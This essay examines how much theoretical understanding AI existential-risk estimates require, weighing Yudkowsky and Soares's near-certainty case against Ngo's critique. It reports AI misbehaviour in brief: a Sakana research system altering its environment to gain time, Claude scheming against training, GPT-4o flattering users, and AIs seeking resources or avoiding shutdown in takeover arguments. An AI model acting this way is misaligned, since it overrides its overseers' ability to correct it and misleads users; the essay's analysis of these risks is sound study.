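# How much understanding do estimates of existential risk from AI require?

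## What is being estimated, and what the dispute is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many people who work on AI estimate its probability, and their estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay that argues against making such estimates, puts Eliezer Yudkowsky's at roughly 95 to 100 percent, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's at 10 to 20 percent, and the investor Marc Andreessen's at zero. Yudkowsky has written about the danger since the early 2000s.

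Part of that spread comes from ordinary disagreement about AI, and part from people using the same term for different questions. Both reflect an underlying argument, carried on in forum threads, essays and papers since 2021, about how much people must understand before such a number means anything, and whether a government or company needs one to act.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

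In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk* narrowed extinction to *premature* extinction. The reason, according to the philosopher Hilary Greaves in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is that humanity will inevitably die out, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction can be avoided.

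In the AI debate, the clause about lost potential largely determines which outcomes count as existential. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) include extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. They put a disaster that affects a tenth of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery in a lower category, "catastrophic". The definition can give odd results. A war that kills a billion people may not qualify, while a future in which humans live pleasantly in one solar system and AI systems hold everything else may, even though plenty of people would not call that doom.

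The definition also leaves open how quickly the catastrophe unfolds. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken institutions and markets until a modest shock causes a collapse without recovery. Someone who considers only the decisive kind will give a lower estimate than someone who considers both, even if they agree about everything else.

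### P(doom), and what the bare number leaves out

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. P(doom) is a person's credence, given their evidence, that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody has a record of past AI transitions from which to count how many ended badly. Cosmos Institute reports that the term began as an inside joke in rationalist circles in the late 2000s and spread widely after an open letter in 2023.

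The period and conditions an estimate covers can change the figure a lot, even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2100, and that catastrophe would follow quickly in half of all cases. If superintelligence is the only route to doom she considers, her P(doom) is 20% by 2040, 40% by 2100, and 50% conditional on someone building it. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several such readings and adds that each raises its own dispute, such as whether today's language models can lead to general intelligence at all, or how hard it is to align a superintelligence (get it to want what its makers intended).

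What counts as doom moves the figure as well. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, reported a podcast remark by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. He had put at 10 to 20 percent the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead; the headline has only the top of that range, and "apocalypse" for the event. Christiano's credences in 2023 were in fact spread quite widely, depending on the event:

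- 11% that a takeover kills most humans within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete;
- 22% that AI systems take over, whether or not people die;
- 46% that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within those ten years, by a takeover or in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia.

Any of these could be taken as his P(doom). His estimate also depended on how much effort he assumed people would make to prevent a takeover. He gave 15% to a takeover by AI systems that humans themselves build, and about 50% to the same event if nobody tried to prevent it, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent scenario.

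Estimates also depend on which causes of catastrophe they count. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and maybe an 8% chance that AI brings about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as people using it for that purpose. The first figure is relevant to how hard alignment is, while the overall danger from AI includes both.

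Two people can therefore seem to disagree when they don't. A comment under King's essay describes an Alice who puts P(doom) at 90% and a Bob who puts it at 5%. Both think that AI will very probably disempower humanity and that it will probably not kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom, while Bob sees it as a consequence of progress he accepts, so Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. A shared number can just as easily hide a disagreement. *Taboo p doom* describes two people who give the same number, though one imagines AI systems stripping humans for their atoms and the other imagines a slow loss of control in which nobody dies. These outcomes would plausibly need different policies.

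King concludes that people worried about the risk should drop the term "p(doom)". Yudkowsky agrees about dropping it, and *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons. He argues that the useful quantity is the chance of doom given some course of action, and that people with the same number may have wildly different models. He adds that most people lack the calibration training that would make their number meaningful, and that in practice the figure works as a sort of astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

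The replies to that post are good on why the substitute isn't obviously better. Whose policy, one asks, a regulator's or a treaty's? Another notes that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, so "prevent" already has a probability hidden in it. A third calls P(AI takeover) a perfectly reasonable thing to ask about, and thinks that anyone working to prevent a takeover ought to have a model that yields at least a rough figure. The post itself prefers numerical ranges to words like "probably", because people mean different things by the words. It also asks people to separate the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques from the chance all things considered. (One reply objects to this too: whoever builds superintelligence will use the techniques of that day, so the "present techniques" figure may run far too high.)

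The ambiguity is real, but a speaker can remove it in one sentence by naming the event, the period and the conditions. It is therefore a reason to object to numbers stated without those details, but not to credences in general. Removing the ambiguity doesn't answer the harder objection that even a well-defined number may have little support.

### High, precise, stable, decision-relevant

People who attack or defend "confident" estimates of AI risk often confuse four properties. An estimate is high if it is near 100%, precise if its holder can narrow it to a small range, and stable if likely new evidence would not shift it much. It is decision-relevant, relative to another estimate, if the difference between the two would change which action is best.

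A credence can be precise without being stable, and neither property depends on how high the credence is. Suppose someone hands you a coin and tells you that it has either two heads or two tails, with an even chance of each. Your credence that it will land heads is exactly 50%, but looking at the coin will change it to 0% or 100%. With an ordinary fair coin, your credence is also exactly 50%, but looking at the coin doesn't change it.

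A high estimate can be vague. One participant in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities of extinction…?* (2023), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gave an overall P(doom) of a "fuzzy" 90% or more and left about 10% for the chance that his whole model was wrong. He was unsure whether that 10% was too humble or not humble enough. This doubt about whether the theory behind an estimate is right, called model uncertainty, limits how high the estimate can go but doesn't make it more precise.

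Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually with no new evidence in between, and he advised treating his percentages as having half a significant figure. This imprecision should not be mistaken for instability, because a person whose number changes from day to day may still hold a view that no likely experiment would overturn.

Decision-relevance differs from the others because it depends on the decision as much as on the estimate. A householder insures against a fire that she thinks has well under a 1% chance of happening, and it may make no difference to her whether the chance is 0.2% or 0.4%. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 90% and someone who puts it at 99% might back the same treaty. Christiano thought it mattered whether the probability that everyone literally dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it made little difference to what he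 should work on. The same difference might decide whether a legislator supports a ban.

### Odds and bits

Percentages are a poor guide to how far apart two credences are. The odds for a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 95% comes to 19 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and in base 2 their unit is the bit. On this scale Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, becomes an addition:

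new log-odds = old log-odds + log₂ (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Evidence that is twice as probable if doom is coming as it is otherwise adds one bit.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −4.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +4.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +6.6 |

Someone who starts at even odds needs 4.2 bits of evidence to reach 95%, another 2.4 to reach 99%, and 6.7 more to reach 99.99%. The table is symmetrical, so moving from even odds to 1% requires as much evidence as moving to 99%. People who think of low estimates as the modest default tend to forget this.

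A reply in the LessWrong discussion uses the log-odds scale to argue that 10% and 90% are closer than they look. About 6.3 bits separate them, slightly less than the distance from 0.01% to 1%. If that is the right way to look at it, most of the evidence is needed to lift a hypothesis out of the negligible range, and people who estimate 10% and people who estimate 90% disagree over a comparatively modest amount. But log-odds measure the distance between probabilities and don't determine which probability to start from. A person who starts from the record of past technologies, most of which turned out well, and a person who starts from even odds need different amounts of evidence to reach the same estimate.

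### The two claims and the four positions

The dispute is about two claims, and a person can consistently accept both. The first is that only a mature theory of advanced AI can justify a very high or very precise estimate of the risk. The second is that many actions are worth taking once the risk passes some lower level, an action threshold, and that showing the risk has passed this threshold takes less understanding than showing that it is near 100%.

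A mature theory here means a general account of advanced AI that is explicit enough to apply to new cases and has earned trust through testing or derivation. Astronomers can compute the odds of an asteroid impact from orbital mechanics, and nobody has the equivalent for AI. It is less clear how close to that a theory of AI must come to count as mature. On a demanding reading, the theory would predict a system's goals from its training method, and it would have a record of predictions that were made before the results were known and could have counted against it. On a looser reading, a result about nearly all capable systems would be enough, even if it didn't forecast what any particular system will do. An example is the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

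One reply in the LessWrong discussion defends the looser reading with the example of an airliner that has lost every control except the throttle. Without a theory of flying by throttle alone, the pilot can't predict how long the flight will last or where it will end, but he can predict that the plane will come down and that few of the possible landings are good. Another participant asked how anyone had determined that they were aboard such a plane, and a third pointed out that a ship nobody can steer just bobs about harmlessly. Both objections seem right up to a point. A coarse prediction doesn't need a detailed theory, but someone has to show that AI is like the plane rather than the ship.

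Even the vocabulary for such a theory is unsettled. *Are we locked into p doom* tries to lay out the standard argument as a tree of claims, but gets stuck on what counts as a goal, whether indifference to humans is a form of misalignment, and which capabilities make a system dangerous. A theory is hard to test when its central terms are loosely defined, because its defenders can reinterpret them after seeing the result.

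People disagree about the two claims. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that existing theory already supports near-certainty. As their critic describes the view, if anyone builds superintelligence, it is approximately guaranteed that everyone dies, and this is about as obvious as that a human would lose at chess to a top engine. Others hold that such confidence needs a better-tested theory. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion found anything from 10% to 90% reasonable in a field that still lacks an agreed framework, and thought the field could not support more confidence in either direction. Cosmos Institute goes further and holds that no current P(doom), high or low, is fit to guide policy, because nothing short of the catastrophe could correct it.

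The remaining position is that a modest probability is enough to act on. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) complains that when colleagues dismiss AI risk, he often cannot tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think it is right to ignore a non-negligible risk. He argues that even a 1% chance that people will develop a technology within a decade that humanity could not be confident of surviving warrants urgent research and precaution.

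## The case that existing theory supports near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a general audience, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. MIRI's research leadership gives a related estimate, putting the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

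Both claims are conditional, and the people who make them care about the conditions. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo summarised Yudkowsky in 2021 as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected to the word "will". In their published dialogue, Yudkowsky says that humanity is well over an order of magnitude away from surviving on current courses, but that this results from what people are doing and is not inevitable.

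The argument has four steps: solving hard problems requires steering toward outcomes, training doesn't determine which outcomes, most possible outcomes exclude people, and nobody can correct the first serious failure.

### Hard problems require steering

In this argument, "wanting" describes behaviour. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI as wanting an outcome, whether or not it feels anything, if it reliably steers the world toward that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change.

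*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable systems to behave this way. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F it will run the heater forever. A beaver can probably do better, because if the first twigs it picks up are rotten, it can learn to avoid twigs that look like them. A driver who has learned the street map can plan journeys she has never made, which she couldn't do if she had only memorised the turns for one journey. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection keeps producing mechanisms like the map, because a model of the world combined with a search for plans overcomes more obstacles than a list of reflexes. Since even a little planning helps, they think both evolution and AI training can develop this ability gradually.

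MIRI argues for a stronger version, in which solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Ngo when he said that a system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thinks the same is true of scientific research and taking over the world, since both involve modelling reality, choosing subgoals and finding actions that bring about a result.

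Ngo wasn't convinced. He suggested that humans seek power largely because they evolved in environments that rewarded it, and that the language model GPT-3 could already do some reasoning while pursuing very little. He added that people who don't know how two abilities work may wrongly assume that they come together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect anything that can see to hear as well. He also conceded that an AI might become superhuman at formal proofs without pursuing goals in the world, but said he could see no way to use such an AI to stop other people from building a dangerous one.

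This step therefore rests on a general principle about problem-solving, illustrated with animals. The leading companies are also trying to make their models goal-oriented because such models are useful. That alone is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, even if the principle describes only a tendency. It is a weaker reason to expect single-minded AI, because an agent can work toward a goal without taking extreme measures to guarantee it, as an accountant does when preparing a tax return.

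### The coherence argument

One attempt to make the first step precise starts from the idea of waste. In an example from Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, mushroom to onion, and pineapple to mushroom. It starts with a slice of pineapple and pays a penny to swap it for onion. It then accepts free swaps to mushroom and back to pineapple, which leaves it with its original slice and one penny less. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, keeping the slice and the penny) does strictly better.

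No set of scores fits these preferences, because they form a circle in which each topping would need a higher score than the next. An agent that ranks the toppings consistently avoids the trap and chooses as if it were maximising a score, or utility.

The idea extends to risky choices. Suppose a delivery agent burns 10 litres of fuel on one route to avoid a 1% chance of losing a parcel, but won't burn 5 litres on another route to avoid a 2% chance of losing an identical parcel. If it reversed both choices, it would save 5 litres and lose fewer parcels on average. To avoid such waste, it has to trade fuel against risk at the same rate everywhere, say 4 litres per percentage point. It then acts as if it valued a parcel at 400 litres and were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

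The argument concludes that sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies and will therefore act like maximisers of expected utility. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* sets out this argument and rejects its first premise, that theorems show any other kind of agent to be liable to follow dominated strategies. The best-known theorem in the area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that a utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy certain axioms. It doesn't prove that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose anything. For example, an agent that has no ranking at all between two options breaks an axiom, but may still never pay to go round the pizza circle.

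A second objection is that the conclusion rules out too little. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace reports the AI researcher Rohin Shah's version of it, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground, for example, maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches. Grace thinks the arguments still show a pressure toward goal-directed behaviour, but that is much weaker than a theorem about what advanced AI must be like.

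Yudkowsky doesn't think the argument depends on the formal version. He compares people who dismiss it because real agents aren't ideal to someone who thinks his engine is exempt from thermodynamics because it isn't the idealised engine in the physics textbook. In his view, real agents get results only insofar as they approximate the ideal. He also told Ngo that seeing this pattern everywhere probably takes homework exercises, and that he hadn't worked out what they should be. This is a problem for a theory that is supposed to support near-certainty because, unlike a theorem, an insight that its holder has trouble conveying can't be checked by other people.

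### Training doesn't fix the goal

Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It may end up caring about red barns, but it could also paint the barn because it likes bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner. In a passage quoted by Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares say a mixture of many such preferences is most likely. The differences between these preferences don't show during training, but they start to matter when the AI becomes much smarter and has more ways to satisfy its preferences.

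This general principle is hard to dispute, since any finite record of behaviour is consistent with more than one motive. But it doesn't establish how far the actual motives will be from the intended ones. For that, the argument relies mainly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sex and who invented contraception, which lets them have sex without reproducing. Yudkowsky argues more generally that optimising hard for one thing produces a drive toward whatever correlated with it at the time.

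The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote the critique with the 2.6% estimate, replies that developers, unlike evolution, can plan, and can train an AI in many environments so that it behaves well in new ones. Harms accepts that this difference is important and offers some hope, but he doubts it will be enough. He imagines a human mind that has been uploaded to a computer and has edited itself to want only accounting work. He points out that almost nothing in an AI's training deals with how to treat such a being, much as nothing in our ancestors' lives dealt with condoms.

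Current systems provide some direct evidence. Harms lists habits that training has given chatbots and that nobody would want an AI to value for their own sake, such as telling people what they want to hear. Training on human approval made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. These cases show that unintended drives are common, but not how bad they become in a far more capable system. The same chatbots are also pleasant most of the time, which Bentham's Bulldog takes as evidence for his side. Harms answers that they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. He may be right, but by Bayes' rule, if bad behaviour raises the odds of misalignment, good behaviour must lower them at least a little.

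### Most goals leave no room for people

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) says there is no reason to expect an AI to inherit a human lust for power. It would have a reason to take resources from humans anyway, because nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and humans are using resources that it could use. For example, an AI that likes bright colours has a use for more pigment, energy and surfaces to paint. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its tastes.

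MIRI's *The problem* (2025) grants that predicting in detail what a superintelligence would do seems impossible, but argues that most states of the world a superintelligence might aim for are incompatible with human life. MIRI therefore considers it a fallacy to conclude that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones just because the details are unknown.

The principle that resources help with most goals is probably the most secure part of the argument. Very few conceivable goals require living humans, but training doesn't pick goals at random from all conceivable ones. It uses human writing and human judgements, so the argument depends on what share of the goals it tends to produce would be fatal. Harms argues that human values are complex and fragile, so a goal can be largely right and still lead to disaster. For example, an AI that wants approving looks has a partly human goal, but it might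 satisfy that goal with things nobody would call people. This makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't establish that such near misses are almost always fatal, which near-certainty requires.

In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) present the argument more guardedly, as a claim that advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways *under certain assumptions*. MIRI's researchers differ from a cautious reader of that review largely in how sure they are of those assumptions.

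The step also requires the AI to be far more capable than its opponents, since people can switch off a weak system with bad goals. Harms argues that software can copy itself, work at superhuman speed, earn money and operate machines, and that it might win through economic competition or persuasion without any war. He also cites early signs of resource-seeking and self-protection, though on a scale that humans could easily deal with. An automated research system from Sakana altered its own environment to get more time to work, and Anthropic's model Claude schemed to protect itself from training that conflicted with its goals.

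### The first serious failure

Engineers usually learn from failures, such as bridge collapses, and build better the next time. Yudkowsky thinks this stops working with superintelligence because the failure kills the people who would have learned from it.

He thinks someone could build a safe superintelligence if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that actually work. But he claims that people now have to get it right on the first try that matters, and before less careful developers build a superintelligence. In 2021 he guessed that, even in the best case, too many groups would have such an AI only three months to two years after the first few did.

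On this view, testing doesn't solve the problem because the tests take place while the AI is still too weak to kill anyone. Harms quotes Yudkowsky's example of an AI that proposes a method for aligning its successors. Its predictions about the weak system all come true. The developers then make the system stronger until their safety depends on the method, and they die the first time a prediction fails.

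Bentham's Bulldog expects warning shots, in which AI systems try something terrible before they are strong enough to succeed, and thinks there is a decent chance governments would then shut the technology down. Harms replies that a shutdown would require people to notice the danger, act together, win, and then keep a more or less permanent ban on something that already exists. He thinks governments would more likely take over the research and race each other.

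By definition, nobody survives a fatal error to correct it, but the claim that smaller failures won't teach people enough beforehand needs evidence. That claim is a forecast about how quickly AI will improve and how governments will behave, and a theory of goal-directed agents is little help in predicting either. Nobody has observed a system at the relevant level of capability, so the support for the claim comes from general experience of engineering and politics.

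### Forecasting the end without the path

People who accept this argument often can't say how the catastrophe would happen, and they don't think they need to. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a game against Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They would have to be as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they could easily predict that it would win. They argue that as an AI gets better at steering toward an outcome, its individual actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach that outcome. In *Resources for Part II*, they say that the extinction story in their book "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways.

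Yudkowsky also compares proposals for easy alignment to perpetual motion machines. An inventor who learns why one design fails comes back with a more complicated one, whose flaw is harder to find. A physicist doesn't need to find it, because conservation of energy rules the machine out. Someone who understood steering as well as physicists understand energy could presumably dismiss an alignment scheme without finding its specific flaw.

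The chess and thermodynamics comparisons support a coarse forecast without a detailed one, as does the airliner with only its throttle. But Stockfish's programmers chose its goal, so we know what it is trying to do. For a superintelligence, the chess analogy supports only the prediction that it will achieve its goals, whatever they are. Extinction follows if nearly every goal it might have excludes people. Near-certainty therefore depends heavily on that claim about goals, which the chess example doesn't support. Thermodynamics has passed an enormous number of tests, and critics of the AI argument ask for advance predictions of the same kind.

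### A claim or a level of confidence

Harms thinks that people who call the book overconfident have misread it. They confuse its thesis, which is a claim about the world, with the claim that readers should give that thesis a probability above 90%. He says that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error, because no single short book on a controversial subject should make anyone that sure.

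He also separates the thesis from two other points he finds in the book: that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better methods. The book's introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", according to *Resources for Introduction*, and Harms reports that the authors consider the title thesis an easy call, but not the question of whether humanity will build superintelligence soon.

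A claim can be true even if nobody has enough evidence to be sure of it, and showing that Yudkowsky is overconfident wouldn't show that superintelligence is safe. But that distinction doesn't give anyone a reason to be nearly certain, and those who hold Yudkowsky's view say that they are. MIRI published its figure. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without an alignment breakthrough. He adds that Yudkowsky doesn't stand behind any such number and that his absolute estimates of doom have been very unstable. Harms thinks it fair to criticise Yudkowsky for overconfidence, but he also thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that someone builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed.

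Harms says the confidence that a reader can't get from the book comes from years of looking very hard for solutions and not finding any. Failed searches are evidence, but their strength depends on how likely the searchers were to succeed if the problem were manageable. Suppose a small group would have had an even chance of solving a manageable problem in that time, and no chance of solving an intractable one. Its failure would then double the odds that the problem is intractable, taking someone from 50% to 67%. To get from 50% to 95% on the failure alone, she would have to think the group had about a 95% chance of success if the problem were manageable.

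### Byrnes's route through a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes reaches a high estimate in another way. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he calls it "bizarrely over-optimistic" to put P(doom) at 50% or less. He agrees with most alignment researchers that today's language models probably aren't scheming beneath a friendly surface, but he worries about what comes after them.

Language models get most of their ability from pretraining, in which they learn to continue human text. Byrnes illustrates this with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. A model with random settings might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with probability 0.1%, and a model after all its later training with probability 30%. In log-odds, pretraining accounts for about 156 bits of the improvement and later training for about 9. Because the model is largely imitating people, its kindness, like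 kindness in human writing, usually isn't cover for a plot.

Further training can upset this. Rewarding a model for pleasant answers removes a lot of rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate real kindness from kindness that would end in betrayal given the chance, because the two look the same. Rewarding it for success on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics, favours whatever works, including cheating. Byrnes therefore expects language models to become more dangerous as developers rely more on the second kind of training.

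Byrnes expects the larger danger to come from what he calls brain-like AGI, a kind of AI not yet invented that would learn roughly as human brains do. It would plan its actions and get its desires from a reward signal, without imitating anyone. He illustrates this with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. A watcher with no social instincts would learn from Ahmed that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if the watcher already wants some, but wouldn't come to care about Ahmed or about queuing politely. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would treat everyone this way unless its designers found a way to write kindness into the reward, and nobody yet knows how. Rewards written in code also tend to have loopholes. One program meant to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing.

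The support is again of different kinds. The Tetris program is an observation, the watcher in the queue is an analogy with people who lack social drives, and the change in AI methods is a forecast. Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky about the evolution analogy, about how far an AI's preferences will concern only future consequences, and about how small a target alignment has to hit. He considers alignment very hard, but less intractable than Yudkowsky does.

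His estimate depends most on the forecast. Friendly chatbots hardly lower the estimate, because he expects a different kind of AI to replace them. It would fall if language models reached superintelligence while still getting most of their abilities from imitation, or if someone worked out how to write a reward that made an AI care about people for their own sake.

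## The case that near-certainty needs a better-tested theory

Some researchers accept much of the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe but think nobody knows enough to be 95% sure that it will. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made this objection in his 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky. He agreed that an AI with strongly goal-directed reasoning would be very dangerous. But Yudkowsky was making confident claims about machines that nobody had built, and Ngo thought a theory that could support such claims should also have had some success with things people could already check.

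### The surprise of deep learning

Ngo and Yudkowsky began with a case in which Yudkowsky's arguments had missed something important. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would become powerful, Yudkowsky had stressed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and so gets better at making itself smarter. Over the following decade, companies built powerful systems by a more ordinary method, training neural networks on very large numbers of chips.

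Yudkowsky didn't think this refuted him. He still expects a sufficiently smart AI to improve itself rapidly if people lose control of it, and he said that something else had happened first. But he called his oversight a foreseeable mistake and said that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in similar ways.

Ngo replied that the case for extinction assumes, without saying so, that no other development will make the argument about goal-directed AI irrelevant first. Someone in 2008 who knew that a surprise was coming in AI, but not what it was, should have been less confident that recursive self-improvement would be important. Ngo thought the same reasoning applied to the argument about goals.

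Yudkowsky agreed that another surprising revolution was quite possible, but he objected to expecting one that happens to help. He compared this to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball drawn was a 37. He put the chance that such a "miracle" saves humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

He is right that an unknown surprise isn't good news in itself, but it could still remove the reason for a very high estimate. If the argument for that estimate stopped applying, a person would return to the estimate she would have given without it, and few people would say 95%.

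### What the theory has predicted

Ngo asked for successful predictions that someone had made using expected utility theory, perhaps in economics. Yudkowsky said he considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence, because the abilities that evolved to get humans around the savanna also took them to the Moon. He also said that people want some things more than others, judge some outcomes more likely than others, and combine these preferences and judgments when they choose. If a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they look for another.

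Yudkowsky said the theory had made few successful new predictions because people had usually made the same predictions already, on shallower grounds. He imagined a man who hears that evolutionary psychology predicts sexual pleasure and dismisses it as common sense. The prediction still counts, because creatures could have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills instead. Ngo agreed that most of a powerful theory's predictions won't be new, but he expected it to have produced some that were.

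Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction about AI. He said that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many new kinds of problems, the network will tend to weigh outcomes by how much it values them and how likely they are, and will divide its resources accordingly. He qualified this with "by default, usually, roughly". But Ngo was asking for predictions that had already come true.

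Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how much a theory gains from explaining what people already know. Bayes' rule supports Yudkowsky here, because it considers how probable the theory made an observation, not whether the observation came before or after the theory. But someone who already knows the answer can adjust her reasoning until the theory seems to imply it, often without noticing. If a theory makes an observation certain and its rival gives it an even chance, the observation provides one bit of evidence for the theory. If the theory's supporters could have explained the opposite observation just as easily, it provides none, and an outsider may be unable to tell which case applies. Ngo said that stating predictions in advance was almost the only reliable protection against this mistake.

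Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people already know how both turned out. He said he would love to have a theory with detailed and successful advance predictions, but suggested that this was an unrealistic wish. He pointed out that the best political forecasters make well-calibrated predictions about murky questions, often without any explicit theory. Ngo thought the shortage of examples made it more worrying that the theory hadn't predicted anything new about the ones available.

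Yudkowsky then compared himself to someone lost in a forest who works out roughly which way is north and starts walking. He said it would be a mistake to walk as confidently as if he had a detailed map. He also said that if the question were about thermodynamics, he would just declare the proposed machine impossible and end the debate.

That concedes much of Ngo's point. A rough theory can be a good reason to act, and Yudkowsky is right that waiting for a more precise one can be foolish, but it is hard to see how a rough theory could justify near-certainty about the outcome. The comparison with political forecasters isn't much help either, because they earn trust by answering many questions and finding out how often they were right, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

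### Probability theory and Newtonian gravity

The argument continued in public comments, which Shah and Yudkowsky quote in a later dialogue. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was treating two different kinds of ideas alike. Newtonian gravity is a claim about the physical world, and it earned trust partly because astronomers used it to predict the existence of Neptune, whereas probability theory is a tool for reasoning, and people's trust in it doesn't depend on discoveries of that kind. In his view, expected utility theory is more like probability theory, so people should ask how we know that some real thing resembles the abstraction, rather than whether the theory is powerful in general.

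This answers one version of Ngo's request, since mathematical results don't need to be confirmed by a successful prediction like that of Neptune. But the claim that future AI systems will resemble ideal agents closely enough to kill everyone is about the physical world, so it needs the kind of evidence that the theory of gravity needed, however secure the mathematics is. Astronomers found Neptune using both calculus and a law about how planets move, and the AI argument lacks something like that law.

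Ngo replied that the abstraction might not be definite enough to predict anything. He compared it with reflexivity, the investor George Soros's theory that beliefs about markets change the markets. When an enthusiast says that reflexivity predicts some event, an outsider has little way to check. Ngo wrote that expected utility is well defined in certain artificial problems, but that applying it to the rest of the world may involve only vague intuitions. Someone could similarly apply fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows. He wanted advance predictions for the same reason people ask each other to bet, to separate a definite idea from an evocative metaphor.

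I don't think Yudkowsky's distinction deals with this, because a tool for reasoning has to be definite too. One commenter defended him by saying that people with good judgement can recognise a sound theory and should trust themselves. Ngo was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but asked what other people should believe when they don't have time to absorb and test those intuitions themselves.

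### Thermodynamics, and where a theory applies

Several commenters defended Yudkowsky by developing the comparison with thermodynamics. The Carnot limit is the highest efficiency that physics allows an engine running between two temperatures. One commenter wrote that if someone showed him an engine that seemed to beat this limit, he would suspect a hidden energy source long before he doubted thermodynamics. Another noted that the conservation of energy follows from a deeper symmetry in the laws of physics, and that people who understand the connection can no longer imagine a world just like ours except that energy isn't conserved. He thought that a strong enough case for a theory outweighs general worries about bias and missing predictions, so a critic of Yudkowsky should point to a specific way in which AI differs from what the theory describes.

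This defence leaves out how to tell whether a sound theory applies to a particular case. In a short correction in the same thread, someone pointed out that the limit applies only to *heat* engines. An electric motor can convert energy more efficiently than a Carnot engine working between ordinary temperatures without breaking any law of thermodynamics, because it isn't a heat engine. Similarly, a commenter who sided with Ngo observed that addition may be a deep theory and still be no use for describing operations in which the order matters. The person who had raised the Carnot example agreed that it was reasonable to ask how anyone could tell that a theory is relevant to a new domain.

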